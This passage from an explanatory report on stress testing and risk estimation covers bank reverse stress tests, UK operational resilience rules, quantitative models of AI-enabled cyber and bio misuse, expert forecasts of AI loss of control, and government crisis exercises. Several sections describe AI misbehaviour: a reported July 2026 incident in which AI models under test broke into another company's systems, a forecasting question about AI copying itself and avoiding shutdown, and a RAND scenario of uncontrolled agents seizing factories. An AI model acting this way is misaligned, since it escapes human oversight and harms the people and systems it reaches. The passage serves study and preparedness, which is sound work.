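Each bank could combine up to five events. The most common included wars, interrupted supplies of energy and other goods, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which was not necessarily the most likely.

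The economic effects varied too. Some banks imagined an ordinary recession and others a recession with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others. Most of the damage came from bad loans in some cases and from lower interest income in others. The banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide any new support.

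Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the 300 basis points. The ECB pointed out that an implausibly severe scenario could mean either that the bank is safe or that its model is not sensitive enough to shocks. If a model understates every loss by half, the bank needs roughly twice the shock to reach the target. A supervisor is more likely to question such a scenario than the small loss that the same error would produce in an ordinary stress test.

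The ECB found other weak points in the submissions. In some, loan losses fell as the economy got worse. Several banks projected little strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress, fell only from 186% to 163% over the year, well above the minimum of 100%.

Cyberattacks were the most common operational problem. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed them and 57 ranked them first. But operational disruptions did not count towards the 300 basis points, so the exercise reveals little about how a cyberattack alone could cost a bank that much capital.

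#### When many banks have the same plan

The banks also had to say how they would limit the damage. The table shows some of the actions they planned.

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends and other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise capital or issue shares | 22% |

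These actions may each be sensible for one bank, but the ECB warned that they could work less well if many banks took them at once. The ECB (2026) also criticised banks that assumed they could sell loans or raise capital on good terms in a bad market.

The bank whose ratio has fallen to 9% has €5.4 billion of capital left. Suppose it sells €10 billion of corporate loans and repays some of its debts. If buyers pay 98 cents per euro, it loses €200 million on the sale, but its risk-weighted assets shrink to €50 billion and its ratio rises to 10.4%. If other banks are also selling and the price is 85 cents, it loses €1.5 billion and the ratio falls to 7.8%. The sale raises the ratio only if the price is above 91 cents.

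The percentages in the table come from different imagined crises, so they don't show that 40% of banks would ever sell at the same time. A war that cut off energy supplies could still force many of them to sell at once. Haldane's proposed remedy in 2009 was to feed banks' planned responses into a second round of the test, as in a war game. The ECB's results do not include such a round, and supervisors are following up with individual banks instead. The exercise will not change the ECB's capital guidance for banks, though poor risk management could affect their requirements.

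### Blind spots and rankings

The variety of the European scenarios is good evidence that reverse tests can find weaknesses a common scenario would miss, since interest rates can't both rise and fall in a single scenario. If Silicon Valley Bank had asked what would make its depositors leave, it might have looked harder at what rising rates would do to its bonds.

It might also have missed the answer, since a firm can only list causes that someone there thinks of. Most of the conflicts that European banks named were already familiar from the news, and the results can't show what the banks overlooked. Haldane supported reverse tests but also wanted the authorities to set common scenarios, because he thought officials ought to be less prone than bankers to forget old disasters, though he conceded that officials had forgotten them too. The FSA had another use for a regulator's wider view, comparing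 firms' answers to look for a shared cause, such as one supplier whose failure could bring down several firms.

Firms also have to rank the causes they find. The FSA let them do this without giving probabilities, but the ranking still depends on how they divide the causes. If a bank thinks a cyberattack has a 3% chance of ruining it and a property crash 2%, the cyberattack ranks first. But if it splits the cyberattack into three types with a 1% chance each, the property crash ranks first, even though the risks are the same.

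A ranking also doesn't show whether the most likely cause is likely enough to spend money on. The order could be the same whether the top cause had a yearly chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000. Yet the British rule requires firms to act when the risk of failure is "unacceptably high", and they can't judge that from the order alone.

Some precautions depend less on the ranking. Extra cash usually earns less than loans, but it would help the bank in the example whether rumours or hackers drove its depositors away. It would also help against causes missing from the tree.

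## Since 2018: impact tolerances in UK operational resilience rules

British regulators also want financial firms to be ready for interruptions to their services whatever the cause, from computer failures to cyberattacks. They require banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest it could be down before the harm became intolerable, and to make sure they could restore it within that time. When setting this limit, the firm assumes the service has already failed and ignores how likely the failure was.

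### TSB's lost weekend

Over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system built by a subsidiary of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The customers' data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking began failing almost at once, and the problems spread to all 550 branches. TSB did not return to normal until December, according to the Bank of England. It paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

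TSB already had something like an impact tolerance. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) records that the bank thought its business would suffer material harm if its main computer suppliers' services stopped for more than 24 hours. But it had not adequately rehearsed recovering from such a large failure. The new system used two data centres running together, either of which could take over from the other. TSB had planned to test both, but in the weeks before the move its IT staff informally agreed to test only one. Nobody raised this decision with the board, which considered a 972-page memo before letting the move go ahead. Faults in how the two centres were set up later cut off customers using the app and website.

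TSB also had a list of 22 project risks, which it never changed after December 2016. The list did not explicitly include poor work by the supplier. A bank that starts instead from "customers can't reach their accounts" has to plan a recovery even if it has overlooked the cause.

### From discussion paper to deadline

Three months after the failure, the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and supervises markets, proposed impact tolerances in a discussion paper, *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018). This work was under way before TSB's troubles. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had called for regular tests against cyberattacks in June 2017. But the FPC said the failures at TSB and the card company Visa had shown the importance of other kinds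 of disruption, and the paper covered disruption from any cause.

The regulators reasoned that firms cannot prevent every failure and often learn what a service depends on only when something breaks. They distinguished an impact tolerance from an ordinary recovery target, which a firm expects to meet with high probability. A firm should exceed its impact tolerance only in the most extreme scenarios.

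In 2019 Parliament's Treasury Committee accepted that banks could not provide uninterrupted service, but called prolonged or regular failures unacceptable. Bird & Bird's *New Treasury Committee Report on IT Failures in the Financial Services Sector* says the committee wanted clear guidance on setting tolerances. Regulators consulted on rules in December 2019 and published the final version in March 2021. Mondaq's *Final joint FCA, PRA and BoE rules and guidance* reported that the main changes gave firms more time and flexibility. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to identify their important services and set tolerances, and until 31 March 2025 to be able to stay within them.

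### A payment service with a six-hour limit

A bank might identify sending customers' payments as an important service. It would not list its payroll department or payments database separately, because the rules cover services to people outside the firm.

To set the tolerance, the bank imagines longer and longer outages on its busiest day. After six hours, customers start missing house purchases and wage payments. After 12 hours, depositors may lose confidence and endanger the bank. The FCA is concerned with the harm to customers and the PRA mainly with the danger to the bank, so the bank has two tolerances. The PRA lets it concentrate on the stricter one, which is six hours.

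Next, the bank maps everything the service needs, including account records, the staff who approve large payments, the link to the payment network, and fraud-checking software that a cloud company runs. The bank remains responsible for meeting the tolerance even if the cloud company fails.

The bank then tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios. The times below are invented.

| Scenario | Time to find the problem | Time to restore payments | Total outage |
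|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre fails | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| The cloud company's fraud checks stop | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Hackers alter payees' account numbers | 3 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Power fails nationwide for three days | none | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The bank clearly fails the third test. It could restart payments sooner with the altered account numbers, but the PRA does not count a service with unreliable data as within tolerance. The bank decides to keep a clean copy of its records on a separate system, which cuts the time to restore payments from nine hours to two and the total outage to five hours.

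The result of the second test depends on how the bank measures disruption. Its staff can check payments by hand, but only 1,000 an hour instead of the usual 5,000. If the tolerance also requires at least half the normal volume, as the rules allow, the bank fails this test too and may need a second supplier.

The bank also fails the fourth test, but the PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance without essential infrastructure such as power. It still wants firms to test scenarios they expect to fail. The board must decide whether each failure is acceptable and be able to explain why.

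### The cyber stress tests of 2022 and 2024

The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test used a scenario like the one with altered account numbers. In it, an attacker and a malicious insider changed payees' details at two firms at once, and the firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. Participants worked through their response in a desktop exercise. The benchmark was the FPC's own tolerance, that the financial system should complete payments by the end of the day they were due. The test was exploratory and not pass-or-fail.

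Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, reported that trying to recover by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline. In other cases, firms could not recover until another organisation did, such as a payment system operator. The FPC revised its tolerance to allow for both situations. Firms must now prepare for days when they can't or shouldn't meet the deadline, and invest in ways to limit the damage. For retail customers, these could include emergency cash and larger overdrafts.

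The exception is sensible because paying thieves is worse than delaying legitimate payments. But it makes the standard less clear, because a slow firm can argue that waiting was safer.

The 2024 test concerned settlement, the stage at which buyers and sellers exchange money and securities. Participants worked through a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. In *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) judged that the firms were good at modelling the scenario and at responding and recovering, but that most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance and of how their own decisions could spread the damage.

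Some firms chose to process no transactions during the disruption, partly because they thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers' payments first. The FCA replied that prioritising the payments that matter most for financial stability was unlikely to break those rules, and that rigidly processing payments in order was more likely to. This was useful because the regulator could correct the misunderstanding before a real attack.

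Reconnecting after an attack is harder. A firm may disconnect from others to stop an infection spreading, and those firms may want independent assurance before letting it reconnect. Participants acknowledged that getting this assurance could take longer than both their own tolerances and the FPC's. If the bank in the example restored its payment system in five hours but waited four more for an outside check, its customers would be without payments for nine hours.

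### Lloyd's tests the loss of a broker

Lloyd's runs a similar exercise each year for managing agents, the firms that run its syndicates. In the 2025 scenario (Lloyd's, 2026), a cyberattack disables a large broker, a firm that places insurance and passes claims to the insurers. Lloyd's and its service providers suspend the broker's access to the market's systems on 6 January and restore it on 19 January. In the meantime, managing agents have to pay claims and renew policies by other means.

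Most participating agents (84%) expected to stay within their tolerances, while 8% did not and 8% did not know. These figures are weak evidence of resilience because each agent judged its own performance against a limit it had set itself. An agent with a generous tolerance could expect to meet it while a faster competitor with a strict tolerance did not. Many agents also said that manual workarounds, such as meeting in person and stamping paper documents, would be hard to scale up for a long outage.

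Answers about specific preparations are more informative. Only 71% had a procedure for disconnecting a third party and 62% had one for reconnecting it. If the broker stopped answering, 20% would wait two or three days before investigating, which would use up any tolerance measured in hours. The exercise also showed that some policyholders might have no way to report a claim without their broker. An insurer can fix that fairly cheaply by putting its own contact details on its policies and website.

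### Progress since the deadline

In January 2026, after reviewing firms' work for the 2025 deadline, the PRA told banks to improve their testing. Gerken and Wallis (2026), in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, added that banks should not rely solely on suppliers' assurances and should test for themselves where possible. TSB had made this mistake in 2018, when it relied on a letter from its supplier that was partly a statement of expectations.

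The FCA's *Operational resilience* (March 2026) found that firms had made good progress, buying standby data centres and backups that nobody can alter. But many would still find it hard to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. Firms have least control over their recovery in these cases, so meeting the deadline on paper may be weak evidence of how they would cope. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test that began in April 2026 and is based on a cloud provider's failure. Its findings are due in summer 2027.

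### Where likelihood comes back

The bank in the example could choose six hours as its limit without knowing the probability of an outage, but it needed some idea of what an outage would lead to. The PRA's limit is the point at which further disruption would "pose a risk" to the firm. The chance of depositors panicking might be 5% after 12 hours and 50% after two days, and the bank has to decide how large a chance is too large. The chance of a panic is still easier to judge than the chance of an attack, because the bank can look at how customers behaved in past outages.

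Likelihood matters more in the choice of scenarios. The PRA does not want firms to spend too much time on the relative probability of incidents, but it considers it disproportionate to make them withstand implausible ones. In 2018 the FPC said it could use past economic data to set the severity of a financial stress test but had no such history for cyberattacks. It planned to rely on experts, including the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The FCA now tells firms to consider events like the 2025 failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and warns that scenarios that once seemed implausible "may now be more likely".

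A tolerance also applies to one disruption at a time. If the bank's payments failed for five hours every week, customers would lose 260 hours of service a year and the bank would stay within its limit, but a single seven-hour failure in ten years would exceed it. The 2018 discussion paper suggested that firms could also track their total outages over a year, which would help them spot frequent short failures. Tests of recovery don't show how easily hackers can get in. Regulators check that separately by arranging attacks on banks' real systems, and in 2025 they were still finding gaps in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

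The bank also has to decide how much to spend. Suppose the clean copy of its records costs £1 million a year, and cutting the outage from 12 hours to five would save the bank £40 million. The copy pays for itself if the yearly chance of corrupted records is above 2.5%. If the shorter outage would also save customers and other businesses £160 million, the combined savings justify the cost when that chance is above 0.5%. At 1%, the bank would not buy the copy voluntarily, although the public would benefit. This is a good argument for a rule, but only if the scenarios that regulators treat as plausible are usually likely enough to justify the cost.

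That is easier to establish if the bank ignores the cause. The copy would help whether hackers, a software fault or a careless employee corrupted the records, so the bank can use the combined chance of all of these. It may be confident that the combined chance is above 0.5% without knowing the chance of an attack.

If the bank can afford only one repair this year, it also needs to know how likely each failure is. Suppose a second fraud-checking supplier also costs £1 million a year but would prevent only £20 million of harm in an outage, a tenth as much as the copy. The PRA tells firms to set priorities by the harm a disruption could do, how short the tolerance is, and how far the service is from meeting it, which puts the copy first. But if the cloud company is more than ten times as likely to fail as the records are to be corrupted, the bank should pay for the second supplier first.

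## 2022 to 2026: putting numbers on AI misuse and loss of control

An AI developer choosing between safeguards needs to know which failure is likelier, as does a bank that can afford only one repair. Since 2022 researchers have tried to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes in two ways. Some break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, while others ask experts and forecasters for the probability of the whole event.

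Developers also have a regulatory reason to care, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to model the largest risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. The methods of the Reactor Safety Study work best when analysts can list in advance the ways a machine might fail, which is much harder for an AI system that people can use for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the field "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

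### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on AI misuse. It estimated how much more damage hackers could do with the help of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. These range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to government spies stealing secrets. They favoured already common attacks in which they expected AI to make a difference, and left out unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid.

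In each scenario, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attacker must complete every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

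The researchers next set a baseline for the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. They took the figures from news reports, government agencies and security companies, and mostly used data from before criminals had widely adopted AI.

They then used two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to measure how good an AI system is at hacking. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. In October 2025 the best results were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

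No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful breaches of company networks, so the researchers asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate the relationship. Of the 43 they approached, nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the specialists imagined an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

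Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of expected yearly damage. The invented figures below show one such calculation.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
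| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $50m | $126m | 2.5 times |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the damage more than doubles.

### What the cyber model found

The AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor explained all the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

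Most of these results came from an AI system. The nine specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values.

The researchers ran the ransomware scenario with both the specialists' estimates and Claude's. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

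Expected damage fell in two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given in Claude's output was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off some very large losses and lowered the average. Because the narrower ranges are a flaw in the estimates, the falls are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

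Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assume that attackers can get round developers' safeguards and that defenders do not improve, which raises the damage estimate. Leaving out kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet lowers it. Like the homeland security formula, their model doesn't account for how attackers would respond to a particular defence.

Newer AI systems are better at hacking than those of October 2025. The researchers prepared for this by estimating the damage from a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Once systems reach that level, the benchmarks can no longer be used to tell which is more capable.

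### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five factors and gives a total of $10 million a year. Each factor is uncertain threefold either way, so a factor estimated at 100 probably has a true value between about 33 and 300.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed, the overall uncertainty is therefore a factor of exp(√5 × ln 3), or about 12. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel and the factor is 3⁵, or 243.

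| Relationship between the errors | Overall uncertainty | Range around $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 12-fold | $0.9m to $117m |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | about 70-fold | $0.14m to $700m |
| All move together | 243-fold | $0.04m to $2,430m |

Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. Someone who overrates how useful puzzle-solving skills are to real hackers will probably overestimate the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate. The cyber model partly allows for this by taking every factor in each simulation from the same expert, but it can't correct for a mistake that all the experts share. Because of this method, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very large totals.

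### Why build a model with an unreliable total

Such a model can still rank safeguards. In the example, suppose one safeguard would cut attackers' chance of success by 60% and another would halve the number of attackers. If they cost the same, the first is better whether the true total is $1 million or $100 million. But if the first costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying only if the total is above about $3.3 million, and even the narrowest range in the table extends both above and below that figure.

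The ranking depends on the estimates of 60% and 50%, which may also be wrong, but they are easier to argue about than the total because each concerns one step. Two experts whose totals differ a hundredfold can compare their factors. If they find that they mostly disagree about the number of attackers, they know what to investigate. A model can also show a bottleneck, a step that stops most attacks, where a small improvement in AI could do the most harm.

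Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to refute than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its builders know something is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any result. This argument is strong when applied to cybercrime, which happens constantly, but weaker for rare catastrophes.

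The same researchers hope regulators will eventually set numerical limits on AI risk, just as the US aviation authority requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a limit applies to total risk, so a model that is useful for ranking safeguards may not be accurate enough to enforce it. Jackson and colleagues describe a more modest method that assigns risks to broad bands and records the assumptions behind them.

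### Biology: forecasts and a trial

A model can also improve when someone measures a factor that experts previously had to guess. This has begun to happen in biology, where experts made forecasts before the measurements were available.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments would change that chance.

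| Assumed development | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

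Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This does not mean that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%, because experts who had overestimated the test's difficulty might conclude either that AI was more dangerous than they had believed or that the test was a poor guide to how much AI could help someone in a laboratory.

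Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated the second possibility in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

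Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

An analysis combining all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling, so the trial is good evidence that AI did not make beginners ten times as successful in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Because so few people finished the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

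A model for 2026 should treat the previous year's 1.4 figure as a starting point, because AI systems have since improved and people have had more practice with them. The trial didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI. The trial also didn't measure how many people would try to make a weapon, which any estimate of yearly risk requires.

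The Forecasting Research Institute also examined how much the trial should change estimates of the probability of an epidemic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

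After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat in 2026 found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they would put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double the initial 0.3% estimate, presumably because laboratory skill is just one obstacle.

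AI passed the virology test sooner than forecasters had expected, but it helped beginners less than they had expected. A 2025 estimate of that help based on the test score alone would probably have been too high.

### Loss of control: from 0.1% to 70%

Nobody can run a similar trial of a catastrophic loss of control, so the available figures are mostly judgments about the whole event.

One early large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

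A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. When the organisers of the event, at Harvard University, asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked, and people who attend a talk on AI extinction are probably more worried than most.

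More recent figures vary just as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

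In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively.

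These estimates appear to conflict with those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts anonymously rated the risks they knew about, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. On average, they put the chance of misaligned AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 17% without new precautions and 9% with practical, affordable ones.

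Much of the difference comes from the definition of a catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy was enough. The 2026 panel considered a catastrophe with more than 800 million deaths. The table shows what else varies.

| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
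| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100bn in losses or similar harm from misaligned AI by 2030 | 17% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% (median) |

Only the Delphi figure is specifically about misaligned AI, since the other questions could also cover misuse. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

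Researchers have also asked AI systems the 2023 question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), almost all of the 241 models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This is weak evidence about the real risk, because language models learn largely from what people have written about it.

### Whether discussion narrows the gap

Asking people the same question removes some of their disagreement, but much of it remains. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than in a random sample. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

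| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk.

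The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

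In the biology survey, by contrast, the range of estimates for the risk of an outbreak narrowed considerably after people learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. The forecasters had been able to compare some of their beliefs with a measurement, though a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. Most of the questions from the 2023 debate will have answers in 2030, which will show which side was better at predicting the near future. The institute leaves open how much that should support the same side's estimate for 2100.

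## 2024 to 2026: AI crisis exercises and real incidents

Officials can rehearse their response to losing control of an AI system without agreeing whether the probability is 0.1% or 70%. Since 2024, governments and research organisations have held exercises in which an AI system is attacked, misused or out of control. In a real incident in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

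### The first American exercises

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry, including people from OpenAI, spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing a cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA didn't disclose the scenario. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), one benefit was that officials and companies learned whom to contact after an incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft response guide.

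The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a think tank's exercise in April 2025 about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments and had only ambiguous intelligence about the incident. One participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for anything in the scenario.

### An attack by an unknown attacker

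RAND ran another scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. No one controls the agents, which have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

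Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so the president would need at least a rough probability that China was responsible.

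Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications too.

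### A model the government had backed

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises on AI misuse in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, they can also use an equally capable rival with few safeguards, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

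The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had a reason to play down the danger, and so did the government, which would otherwise have to admit that it had backed the wrong product. Public funding gave ministers some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but they had none over the open-weight model.

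### What a discussion can establish

These exercises involved few people, and their results are summaries of conversations. RAND's four groups had 50 participants in total. Of these, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the same group. RAND's staff chose the participants, took the notes and decided which issues mattered most.

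The findings about missing authority and information are still fairly convincing because people can confirm them before a crisis, as with the shortage of bus drivers in New Orleans. If a room of senior officials can't say what would count as a national emergency, either the government has no threshold or it hasn't told the people who would use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

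The exercises provide much less evidence of how well a government would perform. RAND's participants asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, backup systems and secure communications, but they didn't have to pay for these or choose between them. A group that decides to isolate a data centre doesn't find out how long it would take. A mock attack on a nuclear plant does test performance, because the guards can fail to stop it.

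RAND plans to repeat the scenario with some of the improvements in place, such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly. This could show whether faster identification changes decisions. However, each group has only about a dozen people, so RAND would need many groups to separate that effect from differences between the participants.

### The Hugging Face incident

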